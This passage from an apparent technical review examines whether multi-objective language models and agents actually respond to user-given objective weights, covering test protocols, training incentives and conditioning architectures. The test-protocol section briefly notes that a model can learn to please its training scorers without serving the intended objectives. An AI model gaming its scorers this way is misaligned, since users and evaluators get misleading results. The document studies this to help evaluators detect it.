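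Each objective needs its own score because an average can hide a weight that has almost no effect. In one study, researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk with adjustable energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. One training method had the best average selectivity, meaning that a weight affected its own objective much more than the others. But with the same method, the smoothness weight had almost no effect on smoothness, with a slope of 0.009 and a rank accuracy of 0.53.

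Huang and colleagues also use hypervolume to argue that all their policies respond to the weights, but this is much weaker evidence than their slopes. They estimate that an unresponsive policy scoring about 0.5 on each of the five objectives would have a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and their policies' hypervolumes are three to ten times higher. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed 0.5. An unresponsive policy scoring 0.65 on each objective would have a hypervolume of 0.116, higher than that of three of their four methods.

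Averages over the weights can hide failures too. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) measures "abandoned preference mass", the share of weights at which a model gets less than 90% of a reference model's utility. If the reference is the best achievable value, the careful chatbot's abandoned preference mass is two thirds, because it falls short at all weights below one third and above two thirds. The measure helps locate failures, but the researchers calculate it from each run's final Pareto front. To detect a backwards chatbot, an evaluator would have to use the result obtained at each requested weight.

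Bonin and colleagues also counted how many distinct trade-offs each model effectively offered, but found this count less informative. In one case, a model kept its variety of trade-offs while losing value everywhere. The count didn't reveal this loss, but the abandoned share was 100%.

### A test protocol

No single measure covers all of these failures, but five steps together catch most of them.

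1. Sweep the weights from 0 to 1, including both ends, on the same prompts or starting conditions. With more than two objectives, change one weight at a time and keep the others in proportion. Record every objective's score and the weighted sum, then report rank correlation, span and reversals for each objective. This detects weights that have no effect or the wrong effect. The ends matter because a model that ignores its weights often loses most there, as the careful chatbot does. Huang and colleagues' sweep stops at 0.05 and 0.95, so it would miss a failure that appears only at the extremes. A sweep alone can't show whether a flat stretch is a failure or the best behaviour.

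2. Shuffle the weights as a control. Randomly reassign the recorded results to different requested weights, recalculate the average weighted sum, and repeat many times. If the model follows its weights, the real pairing should beat nearly all the shuffled ones. On average, shuffling lowers the perfect chatbot from 0.76 to 0.52, leaves the careful one at 0.60 and raises the backwards one from 0.28 to 0.52. The control detects whether the match between request and result matters, but not whether the model uses the weights precisely. A chatbot that only checks which weight is larger, then refuses or answers in full, drops from 0.75 to 0.50. That is a slightly bigger drop than the perfect chatbot's.

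3. Train specialists for several of the same weights, using the same data, scorers and penalties. A flat stretch in the conditioned model is probably justified only if the specialists also behave alike there. Specialists may not reach the best achievable result, though. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, LambdaMix's span was about four times that of comparable specialists on helpfulness and three times on harmlessness, and at equal weights it beat them on both scores. The reference at each weighting should therefore be the best result from any model, including the conditioned model's own results at other weights. Even that may be too low, in which case the test underestimates the shortfall.

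4. Score the answers with scorers that played no part in training, such as independent reward models or human raters. This can reveal that a model has learned to please its training scorers without serving the intended objectives. Karouzos and Aletras used the same scorers for training and testing in their comment-rewriting task, so that result can't rule this out. New scorers will still miss any flaw they share with the old ones.

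5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run. Generating new answers from one trained model measures only the noise in the test, while retraining shows whether the model got lucky. Huang and colleagues used three seeds per method, and Bonin and colleagues used at least 16 for their main comparisons. Even 16 may not be enough for small effects: one of Bonin and colleagues' tests could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. More seeds also won't expose a mistake that every run shares, such as a reward scale that makes a nominal 50/50 weighting act like 90/10.

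## Why can training produce a model that ignores its weights?

Training rewards a model for following its weights only if the weightings used in training call for different behaviour. If they rarely do, a model that ignores its weights can get nearly as much reward as one that follows them.

### How much a model gains by reading its weights

Suppose a model ignores its weights and averages v₁ on harmlessness and v₂ on helpfulness. Its average reward over all the weightings that training draws is

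(average w₁) × v₁ + (average w₂) × v₂

If a model ignores its weights, its average reward across draws is the reward it would get if every draw were the average weighting. Its best option is therefore the behaviour that earns the most reward under that weighting. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They show that if the model doesn't use its weights, its ideal behaviour is the ideal behaviour for the average weighting.

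A model that reads its weights can choose the best behaviour for each draw, so it can earn the average of the best values. The most that reading the weights can add is therefore

average of V*(w) − V*(average w)

where V*(w) is the best achievable value at weight w. The difference is never negative, because the best-value curve is convex. It is zero when a single behaviour is best at every weighting that training draws.

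The example of the chatbot that can refuse, answer in full or answer with care shows how much it matters how the weights are drawn. Researchers often draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random non-negative numbers that sum to one. With both parameters at 1, every weighting is equally likely. Lower parameters put more draws near the extremes, and higher ones put more near equal weights. The table gives the average reward for the careful chatbot, the perfect chatbot and a two-setting chatbot, which only checks which objective has more weight and then refuses or answers in full.

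| How training draws the weights | Careful | Two-setting | Perfect | Gain from reading (perfect − careful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5), mostly near the extremes | 0.600 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.225 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.160 |
| Dirichlet(5, 5), mostly near equal weights | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.047 |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0 |

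All four distributions average 50/50, where careful answers are best, so the careful chatbot is the best one that ignores its weights. Under Dirichlet(5, 5), about 53% of draws fall outside the range where careful answers are best, but most are only just outside it, where a careful answer is nearly as good as the best one. The careful chatbot therefore earns 93% as much as the perfect one. When training draws weights only from 0.4 to 0.6, ignoring them is optimal, even though the careful chatbot falls 0.4 short when a user puts all the weight on harmlessness.

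The weights drawn in training need not average 50/50. If harmlessness always gets more than 60% of the weight during training, a chatbot that always refuses is optimal. A user who then puts all the weight on helpfulness gets a score of 0 when 1 was possible.

The two-setting chatbot fails differently. When most draws are near the extremes, it scores 0.818 out of a possible 0.825, so also learning to give careful answers would add less than 0.01. Under Dirichlet(5, 5), learning this would add 0.024, about half the total gain from reading the weights. Draws near the extremes therefore strongly reward a model for noticing which objective matters more, but barely reward it for learning to balance the two.

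Subtracting the drift penalty from the reward, at the strength used earlier (β = 0.1), lowers the gain from reading uniform weights from 0.16 to about 0.13. For weights between 0.4 and 0.6, it raises the gain from zero to about 0.007, which noise in training could easily outweigh. All these figures come from invented scores, so they illustrate the incentive but don't predict its size in a real chatbot.

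### Collapse to one behaviour or two

Language models have shown both kinds of failure. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) trained models with a method called MO-ODPO. It follows the usual training loop, with Dirichlet weights written in front of each prompt, but the model writes two answers. The update, a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the answer with the higher weighted sum more likely relative to the other.

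Gupta and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter on two tasks. On Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, high values produced a model whose scores stayed close to a single point. The best values were 1.0 for the conversations and 0.7 for the summaries. They conclude that a suitable distribution easily avoids the collapse, but they had to find it separately for each task.

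Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task. Dirichlet(5, 5) worked adequately for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the range of results for humor and helpfulness. Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) restored the range. Compared with Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) and uniform draws, Dirichlet(5, 5) performed best on the first pair of objectives and worst on the second.

The simple derivation explains only part of this. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict more than humor and helpfulness do, since their scorers agreed on 26% of pairs, compared with 38% on the same dataset. A stronger conflict would normally make the best-value curve bend more sharply, so even draws near the centre might reward a model enough for reading its weights. But the derivation doesn't explain why those draws would work best, because in the chatbot example, narrowing the distribution around equal weights reduces the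 gain from reading them. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier study of a method called CLP also found that models with weights in the prompt became easier to steer as the distribution narrowed.

### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation compares the best possible model that reads its weights with the best possible model that doesn't, and assumes that training can find either one. In practice, one network has to learn every behaviour with shared parameters, so an update that improves refusals at 90/10 can also make the model refuse more at 50/50. Drawing weights near the extremes may offer a large reward for reading them but make it hard to learn how to behave at the weights in between.

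Lee and colleagues give a formula that helps show why a network may be slow to start reading its weights. For each objective, the average training update is

average of (weight × gradient) = (average weight) × (average gradient) + covariance of weight and gradient

The gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that objective's score at a given weighting. If the same change would raise the score equally at every weighting, the covariance is zero, and the update is the same as if the program always multiplied the objective's score by its average weight. Training therefore teaches the network to treat weightings differently only to the extent that some parameter changes have different effects at different weightings.

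Longer training may help. On the summarization task, the MO-ODPO model covered only a small range after one pass through the data, and further passes widened it considerably. Lee and colleagues had less success when they reimplemented the method with Llama 2 7B. They tried several Dirichlet parameters and trained for up to four passes, but the scores rose slightly without spreading out. They attribute this to their setup rather than the method, because the original study used a larger model, trained for longer and updated all the parameters.

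They also point out that DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not the gap between them. If one answer beats the other on both objectives, it wins at every weighting, so the model learns nothing about its weights from that pair. If the starting model rarely produces pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless, MO-ODPO has few examples from which the model can learn to use its weights, whatever the sampling distribution.

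Sharing a network also lowers the best score the model can reach on each objective. Gupta and colleagues used online DPO to train specialists on single objectives, and each scored higher on its own objective than the conditioned model did at any weighting. Blends of the specialists gave worse trade-offs, though, because each specialist did badly on the objective it hadn't trained on.

### Drawing more of the weights that score worst

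An average reward can also hide a group of weightings on which the model performs badly. Lee and colleagues prove this with a construction. Suppose 10% of the weightings drawn in training fall in a difficult region, and a change to the model lowers its reward there by 0.1 but raises it by 0.1 everywhere else. The change raises the average by 0.08, so ordinary training favours it. A change like this raises the average whenever the difficult region accounts for less than half of the draws.

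Their method, MAESTRO, changes the sampling distribution during training so that it draws these weightings more often. They call the part that adjusts the distribution an adversary, because it tries to lower the model's average score. For two objectives it works as follows:

1. The program starts with Dirichlet(1, 1), so every weighting is equally likely.
2. It draws eight prompts, each with its own weights, and the model answers them.
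3. It converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 according to how the answer compares with the rest of the batch on that objective. It then adds up those numbers using the drawn weights. This stops an objective with large raw scores from dominating the next step.
4. It estimates how much the average of these sums would rise if each Dirichlet parameter rose, and multiplies the parameter by exp(−0.1 × estimate). This moves future draws towards weightings where the model scores badly.
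5. It draws 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and updates the model by reinforcement learning, using the ordinary weighted sum of the raw scores. Then it returns to step 2.

The method needs only eight additional answers for every 64 that train the model. The developer doesn't have to choose a distribution in advance, but still has to choose how fast it changes. Lee and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. They call the adversary's update a heuristic because it compares scores within a batch and so doesn't exactly minimize the model's average reward.

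However, a chatbot can score low even when no chatbot could do better. The perfect chatbot earns its lowest score, 0.6, when harmlessness has between 40% and 60% of the weight, and 0.6 is the best achievable score there. An adversary would move the draws into this range, where reading the weights gains nothing. The careful chatbot earns 0.6 at every weighting, so an adversary would have no reason to move the draws. The shortfall from the best achievable score would be a better guide, but the program would need to know that best score during training.

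In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the weighted score was also much lower near equal weights than at the extremes. They take this as a sign that the adversary was finding real conflicts between objectives. That may be true, but even a perfect model would often score lower near equal weights.

The sampling experiment is the best evidence that the adversary helps, because it compares MAESTRO with the same training under fixed distributions. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered the same range as Dirichlet(5, 5) with a better trade-off at every point. For humor and helpfulness, its lead was larger, and none of the fixed distributions covered the difficult weightings well.

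The researchers also compared MAESTRO with other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups blend the parameters of separately trained models. Panacea trains one model with the objective weights built into its parameters, under a fixed distribution. The table gives each method's weighted score at its worst weighting and the gap between its best and worst scores, averaged over five training runs.

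| Method | Harmless–helpful: worst | Harmless–helpful: gap | Humor–helpful: worst | Humor–helpful: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.03 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 2.16 | −0.05 | 2.31 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

MAESTRO's worst weighting scores much higher than any other method's, except on summarization, where the objectives barely conflict and Bone Soups scored −0.18 to MAESTRO's −0.28. But you can't tell from a worst score whether a model follows its weights. The perfect and careful chatbots both have a worst score of 0.6, and the careful one has no gap. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that a model can get a small gap by ignoring its weights.

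Another of their experiments gives some evidence that MAESTRO still doesn't use its weights fully. If a model ignores its weights and the average draw is 50/50, each objective's score counts half as much as it would for a specialist, so the drift penalty is twice as strong by comparison. Halving the penalty should correct for this. When the researchers divided the penalty by the number of objectives, the results improved, as we'd expect if MAESTRO doesn't use its weights fully. But they also allowed the model to drift further from the original in those runs, which may explain some of the improvement.

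### Rewarding results that match the weights

Another remedy is to change the reward itself, as Ruchte and Grabocka did with the added term described earlier. Their 2021 method, COSMOS, trains a network to minimize

weighted sum of losses − λ × cosine similarity between weights and losses

A network that ignores its weights produces a loss vector that always points in the same direction, so it can't match the weights as they change. The strength λ sets how much this mismatch counts in training. For each batch, the program draws new weights from a Dirichlet distribution and needs only one backward pass, however many objectives there are. On a large set of face photographs, training took 3.30 hours, 7% longer than the 3.08 hours for a network trained on a single task.

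When a network had to recognize both digits in images of two overlapping digits, a small λ gave results close to the best available trade-offs but covered a narrow range. A larger λ widened the range. Changing the Dirichlet parameter affected the quality of the results but not their range, unlike in the language-model experiments.

The added term can pull a model away from the behaviour with the highest weighted sum. Suppose we apply the same idea to the chatbot's scores, where higher is better, with weights of 80/20 and λ = 5. Refusing everything has the highest weighted sum, 0.80. With the added term, the best policy is to refuse about 71% of the time and otherwise answer with care, which has a weighted sum of about 0.74. The direction of its scores still differs from that of the weights by about three degrees.

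Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *PMGDA*, object to that remaining mismatch because they want a solution on the Pareto front whose losses are in exactly the same proportions as the weights. They show that the minimum of the COSMOS formula needn't be such a solution. When they tested the formula with λ = 5 on three artificial problems, the average angles between losses and weights were 11.0, 6.7 and 1.3 degrees. Their own method, which treats the match as a constraint, stayed below 1.5 degrees on all three.

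Zhang and colleagues also argue that λ is hard to tune because the best value varies with the weights. Ruchte and Grabocka's original experiments support the concern about tuning, since they used values from 0.01 on tables of personal data to 8 on the overlapping digits. An exact match in proportions is an improvement only if the user meant the weights as target proportions.

In MOC, He and colleagues' method for language models, the penalty is a looser constraint that applies only when the mean squared difference between the weights and the model's rescaled average scores exceeds 0.1. Each training step mixes the penalty with the weighted sum, in proportions calculated to find an update that improves both. Calculating these proportions exactly would require extra passes through the network, so MOC approximates them. It therefore needs only about as much computation as ordinary single-objective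 training, and He and colleagues used it to train a model with seven billion parameters on one graphics processor.

The penalty can lower a score by design. The rescaling formula turns an average score into 1, which is above both weights at 80/20. The mean squared difference is then 0.34, so the penalty applies and pushes both scores down, helpfulness four times as hard. The weighted sum pushes both scores up, so the net effect depends on how the two terms are mixed. If helpfulness falls and the model becomes no more harmless, the user is worse off.

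The demonstration by He et al. shows how much the standard for judging an agent matters. In their game, an agent spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so it can collect about 100 items in any mixture. The MOC agent collected wood and fish in roughly the proportions of its weights. He et al. also trained separate agents on the plain weighted sum at nine weightings, and they criticize these agents for letting one resource dominate. However, the weighted sum rewards that behavior. With weights of 60% wood and 40% fish, 100 pieces of wood are worth 60, while 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish are worth 52. These agents also did not receive the weights as input, so they could not have been ignoring them.

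The evidence that the constraint helps is better for language models. He et al. trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, all with the objective weights in the prompt, and tested each at eleven weightings. A model that follows its weights should put the results in the right order for each of the 55 pairs of weightings.

| Training objective | Pairs in the right order | Hypervolume |
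|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and constraint | 54 of 55 | 10.9 |
| Weighted sum only | 43 of 55 | 6.3 |
| Constraint only | 28 of 55 | 1.9 |

The counts follow from the rank correlations in the paper. It gives only one result per version, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, adding the constraint improved both the order and the hypervolume, so in this case better control didn't reduce quality. The constraint directly rewards a model for scoring differently at different weightings, but on its own it did no better than chance at ordering the results, so a strong incentive to respond to the weights is evidently not enough to make a network learn to use them.

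## How does the way the weights enter the network affect their influence?

Even when training rewards a model for following its objective weights, it can do so only if the weights reach the calculations that produce its answers. Some models read the weights as text in the prompt, which the network can learn to ignore. In others, the weights change the network's parameters, so the model can't skip them, but training can still cancel their effect. In direct comparisons, changing the parameters has usually given users more control than putting the weights in the prompt, though the comparisons have flaws.

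### Five routes into the network

The simplest way to give a model its objective weights is to write them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues chose this over a separate input because it needs no change to the architecture. The model splits "Be 80% harmless" into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes information from those tokens to the answer through its attention layers. It can ignore the objective weights by giving those tokens almost no attention, or by discarding that information in later layers.

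A second method gives the weights their own input token. A small trained layer turns each number directly into an embedding, as Decision Transformer does with its target reward. If the layer is linear, the embedding of 0.7 is halfway between those of 0.6 and 0.8, so the embeddings automatically preserve the order of the numbers. The model can still learn not to attend to the token.

In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) designed a version of this for language models. Small networks turn the weights into a mask, which multiplies a block of eight trained "virtual tokens", and the result goes in front of the prompt. This gives the network one more way to ignore the weights, by learning the same mask for every setting of them.

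The third route is concatenation, where the weights are extra features alongside the ordinary input. Ren and colleagues use it in a model that ranks search results. If x is the ordinary input and w is the list of weights, a linear first layer computes

Px + Qw + b

where P, Q and b are trained. The weights have no effect if Q is zero. Ren and colleagues consider concatenation generally infeasible for language models, which expect tokenized text. They judged both of their designs mainly by hypervolume, which doesn't show how well either design follows its weights.

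In the fourth route, the weights become part of an adapter. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, replace each adapted matrix in the language model with

W₀ + Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + s Σ wⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ

W₀ is the frozen original. The first sum contains eight directions of change that apply at every weighting. The second contains one direction per objective. Each direction's strength, or singular value, is the objective's weight wⱼ times a trained scale s. The weights have no effect if s falls to zero, or if the objectives' directions all change the answers in the same way.

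The scale matters a great deal. The shared singular values σᵢ mostly lay between 0.01 and 0.00001, so raw weights could easily dominate them. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all gave much worse trade-offs than a scale learned separately for each matrix.

LambdaMix uses the fifth route, a weighted mixture of one adapter per objective. With two objectives, each adapted matrix is

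W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

where B₁A₁ is the first objective's adapter, stored as the product of two thin matrices. The rank r is 8 and the constant α is 128, so the mixture is multiplied by 16. Because the weights sum to one, the part in the second pair of brackets equals

B₂A₂ + w₁(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

The weights therefore act only through the difference between the adapters. Suppose the harmlessness adapter changes some parameter by +0.4 and the helpfulness adapter changes it by −0.2. The mixture changes it by +0.28 at 80/20 and by −0.08 at 20/80. But if both adapters have learned +0.1, the change is +0.1 at every weighting. So even though the network can't skip the mixing step, it can learn adapters so similar that the weights have no effect.

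### An input token that gets little attention

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found a case where a number given to a network barely affected its behavior. They trained a Decision Transformer on recorded runs of "ant", a simulated walking robot, and set it seven different total rewards as targets. The robot earned reward at a nearly constant rate whatever the target, and overshot every target by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues had found much better control on their own tasks, so the same design can respond well to the target on one dataset and barely respond on another.

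To find the cause, Tanaka and colleagues looked at the attention scores in the network's first layer, which are the shares of attention each token gets when the network computes the next action. Tokens describing the robot's state got most of the attention, and the target tokens got very little. The researchers concluded that information about the target nearly vanished at this stage.

The redesign removes the targets from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. First, it adds an attention layer in which states and actions can attend only to target tokens, so the targets get all of that layer's attention. A learned scale then controls how strongly the result affects the states and actions. Second, it uses the target at each step to calculate a multiplier and a shift for the features of that step's state and action.

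This makes the target hard but not impossible to ignore. Training could set the learned scale to zero, and the multiplier and shift start at values that have no effect.

The redesigned network came much closer to its targets. The paper's results section reports that error fell by 44.6% on MuJoCo, a set of simulated-robot tasks, and by 65.5% on Atari games. The introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, but these fit the tables much less well. They are close to the share of the error that remained, so they may be a mistake. Much of the Atari improvement comes from one game, Qbert. Across the other three, the average error fell by about half.

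### Attention is not the same as influence

The paper's ablations (tests with parts removed) show why attention scores are a poor measure of influence. The table gives each version's error on four MuJoCo tasks as a fraction of the original network's error.

| Version | Ant | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only attention, without the learned scale | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
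| Target-only attention, with the learned scale | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Multiplier and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Full redesign | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first version has a layer that gives the targets all of its attention, yet on hopper it was no better than the original. The third version has no attention to the targets, which enter only through the multiplier and shift, and it beat both attention-only versions on every task. These results are averages of three training runs and some are noisy, but the pattern makes attention unlikely to be the main cause.

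An attention score is only a token's share in a weighted average. The token's contribution also depends on the size and content of the vector it passes on, and on what later layers do with it. A token with 2% of the attention could therefore affect the action more than one with 90%. Tanaka and colleagues also measured the scores for only one layer, on one dataset.

The way to test the target's influence is to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes. The ant earned about the same total whatever the target, which comes close to such a test and is much better evidence than the attention scores. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the totals most common in its training data. Alternatively, the robot's state may already show how well the recorded run was going, so a network trained to copy the next action would gain little from using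 the target. More attention to the target wouldn't fix either problem by itself.

### Weights in the prompt against mixed adapters

In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) developed a general framework for language models that take weights as input, either in the prompt or through the parameters, and tested it on two summarization datasets. Karouzos and Aletras used the prompt version as a baseline for LambdaMix.

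The researchers tested four language models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo 3 7B. All four had to answer risky questions helpfully and harmlessly, and solve maths problems while obeying two formatting rules, such as using no commas. The two larger Qwen models also rewrote online comments to remove clues to the writer's age, job or other attributes while keeping the wording. Besides the prompt version, the baselines that receive weights were Panacea, MOC and PRISM, which combines the predictions of several jointly trained branches. The researchers also tested separate specialists, merged adapters and a system that routes between expert adapters.

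The table shows each objective's span (the range of its average scores) and reversals (drops in its average score when its weight rises) across eleven weightings. Each cell lists helpfulness first.

| Model | LambdaMix: spans | Prompt: spans | LambdaMix: reversals | Prompt: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.787, 0.319 | 0.476, 0.153 | 0, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.931, 1.982 | 0.300, 0.379 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
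| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.108, 1.684 | 0.418, 1.205 | 1, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.743, 4.939 | 0.432, 0.459 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

LambdaMix had a wider span than the prompt version in every comparison. On Qwen3.5-9B its helpfulness span was more than six times as wide, and it had one reversal where the prompt version had three. The prompt version still learned to give good answers on that model, with a higher hypervolume than either set of specialists, so poor training doesn't explain its narrow range.

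On Qwen3.5-9B, three other baselines, Panacea, MOC and PRISM, improved little over the untrained model. Panacea's hypervolume was 0.691, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model, and its helpfulness span was only 0.156. All the methods used the same learning rate and a budget of 500 updates, so these three may have needed more training. The result shows that weights can enter through the parameters and have almost no effect, but not that Panacea's design is at fault. In Zhong and colleagues' own experiments, Panacea beat a blend of specialists on the average weighted score at the requested weights, by 14.27 to 11.26 in one setup and 14.68 to 8.59 in another.

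Two other features of the comparison may have favoured LambdaMix. The first is its size. It stores 13.2 million adapter parameters on Qwen3.5-9B, twice as many as the prompt version. The second is the wording of the prompts. They named the objectives with labels like "pku_helpfulness", and in the rewriting task, the user's message asked for a "balanced operating point" at every weighting. For the prompt version, this contradicted any instruction to put all the weight on one objective. In that task, the prompt version's span for keeping the original wording was 0.003 on Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.050 for LambdaMix.

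### When mixed adapters have no effect

A mixture alone doesn't produce control, as the harmlessness results from Karouzos and Aletras's ablation already showed. Their full results for Qwen3.5-9B also include the other scores and a version trained with a fixed mixture and fixed reward weights. Karouzos and Aletras tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

| Varied in training | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Maths accuracy, rule-following | Wording kept, clues removed |
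|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 1.931, 1.982 | 0.287, 0.110 | 0.050, 0.072 |
| Mixture only | 0.116, 0.108 | 0.050, 0.020 | 0.001, 0.018 |
| Reward weights only | 0.138, 0.175 | 0.017, 0.017 | 0.001, 0.009 |
| Neither | 0.117, 0.169 | not tested | not tested |

The formula for the mixture helps explain these spans. If training varies only the mixture, every mixture earns reward for the same half-and-half balance, so the best adapters are ones whose difference doesn't affect the model's answers. If training varies only the reward weights, the model always answers with the adapters mixed half and half. Its answers depend only on the adapters' sum, so training does nothing to make their difference useful. LambdaMix rewards each mixture for the matching balance, so training favors adapters that differ.

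The version that varied neither also provides a baseline, since its spans were 0.117 and 0.169 without any training in following weights. The spans for Panacea, MOC and PRISM on this model were all below 0.2, so they show little sign of learned control. The prompt version's spans of 0.300 and 0.379 were about twice the baseline, so it probably learned to use its weights a little.

LambdaMix starts training with equal weights and gradually introduces more extreme ones, cycling through four settings: all the weight on one objective, all on the other, an even split, and a random draw. The adapters start with no effect, so the model at first behaves like the original at every weighting, and any response to the weights has to come from training.

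### Results that favour other designs

On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix did worse than the system that routes between expert adapters. The router's hypervolume was 0.784 against LambdaMix's 0.763 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.558 against 0.529 on the maths task. Its helpfulness span was also wider, at 6.11 against 3.74. Because the router also uses the weights to choose parameters, its better results are evidence against training the adapters together, not for putting the weights in the prompt. Even plain interpolation between two separately trained adapters gave a helpfulness span of 2.95 on Olmo with no reversals, compared with 0.43 for the prompt version.

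LambdaMix also performed poorly on the rewriting task in its standard form. On Qwen3.5-9B its hypervolume was 0.386, below Panacea's 0.395, and it rose to 0.438 only when the researchers stopped standardizing the scores for each objective. On Qwen3.6-27B, five of the eleven weightings gave identical scores. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that different mixtures produced the same rewrites because the model was already keeping nearly all the original wording. If so, the weights still changed the parameters, but not enough to change the text.

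In Lee and colleagues' comparison, MAESTRO, which puts the objective weights in the prompt, had higher worst-case scores than Panacea, which puts them in the model's parameters. This is some evidence for using prompts, but the two methods also sampled the objective weights differently during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. It does show that a well-trained prompt model can beat one with the objective weights in its parameters.

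### Conditioning on a level of risk

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of giving a model a risk level instead of objective weights. The risk level, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of worst answers that counts in training. At 0.1, the training objective is to raise the average score of the worst 10% of answers, and at 1 it is to raise the average score of all answers.

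One version puts the risk level in the prompt. The other two use it to mix five sets of extra parameters, either in the network's final layer or in its attention layers. A small network called a gate converts the risk level into the proportions of the mixture, because the best behaviour doesn't change linearly with risk. The gate could output the same proportions for every risk level, which would make the risk level irrelevant. This can't happen in LambdaMix, which uses a fixed formula.

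Both parameter versions generally outperformed the prompt on benchmarks of harmful questions, film reviews and toxic text. The attention version was only slightly better than the final-layer version, though Liu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for attention parameters.

These scores are weaker evidence of control than they seem, because a model could score well without using the risk level. On harmful questions, a policy trained only for a risk level of 0.1 scored 8.48, 8.68, 9.06 and 9.14 when judged at levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The conditioned attention model scored 8.54, 8.71, 9.08 and 9.19. The differences are at most 0.06, while scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs. The prompt version may therefore have scored lower because its answers were worse overall, not because it failed to use the risk level. The main experiments also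 used a very small language model, with 70 million parameters.

In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues fixed the risk level used for judging and changed only the level given to the model. The worst answers changed smoothly and mostly in the expected direction, so the attention version does respond to the level it is given.

### Reading a number as an amount

A prompt may also work badly because the model has trouble turning a number into a degree of behaviour. Even if a language model can place 70 between 60 and 80, it still has to learn that 70% harmless calls for behaviour between that for 60% and that for 80%. A mixture of adapters puts the parameters for 70% between those for 60% and 80%, though this doesn't guarantee that the answers will follow the same order.

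*Steerable by Design* (2026) suggests that putting a request in the prompt doesn't always weaken its influence. The paper compares ways to make a model express a requested concept, which requires recognizing a word or phrase rather than interpreting a weight. A model with a built-in conditioning input scored 1.31 for expressing the concept. Pythia-2.8B scored 1.61, the highest in the comparison, after fine-tuning with the concept written in its prompt. The fine-tuning data was made with the paper's own steering method, which may have helped, but after training the prompt could clearly control the answer.

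In the LambdaMix comparison, the prompt version on Qwen3.6-27B reversed only once in ten steps on harmlessness but five times on helpfulness, about as many as chance would produce. It had apparently learned to become more harmless as the first number fell and the second rose, but not to trade the two objectives off in an orderly way. A larger model didn't reliably solve the problem. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.6-27B, the harmlessness span grew from 0.15 to 1.21, but the helpfulness span fell slightly.

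An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training the same model with the same objective weights in different formats, such as "80%", "0.8", "four times as important" and a numerical input token. If only the input token worked well, the problem would be that the model has trouble reading the weights from text. If every format gave the same narrow range of results, the training or the task would more likely be the cause.

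## What happens at extreme or untrained weights?

A model that follows its weights well in training may still be given weights it was not trained on. These may fall between trained weights, as 75/25 does for a model trained at 70/30 and 80/20, or outside the trained range, as 100/0 does for the same model. Weights used in training may also be applied to an objective absent from training, such as humor.

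Good performance at weights between the trained ones is weak evidence of how a model will perform beyond them. Before He and colleagues tested MOC on "unseen preferences", they trained it with all the weight on each objective in turn. Because weights sum to one, every other weighting lies between trained ones, and the researchers describe their test as interpolation.

A weighting can also lie inside the trained range and still get almost no training. When weights are drawn from Dirichlet(5, 5), only about one draw in 560 puts more than 90% of the weight on either objective.

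### Four possible responses

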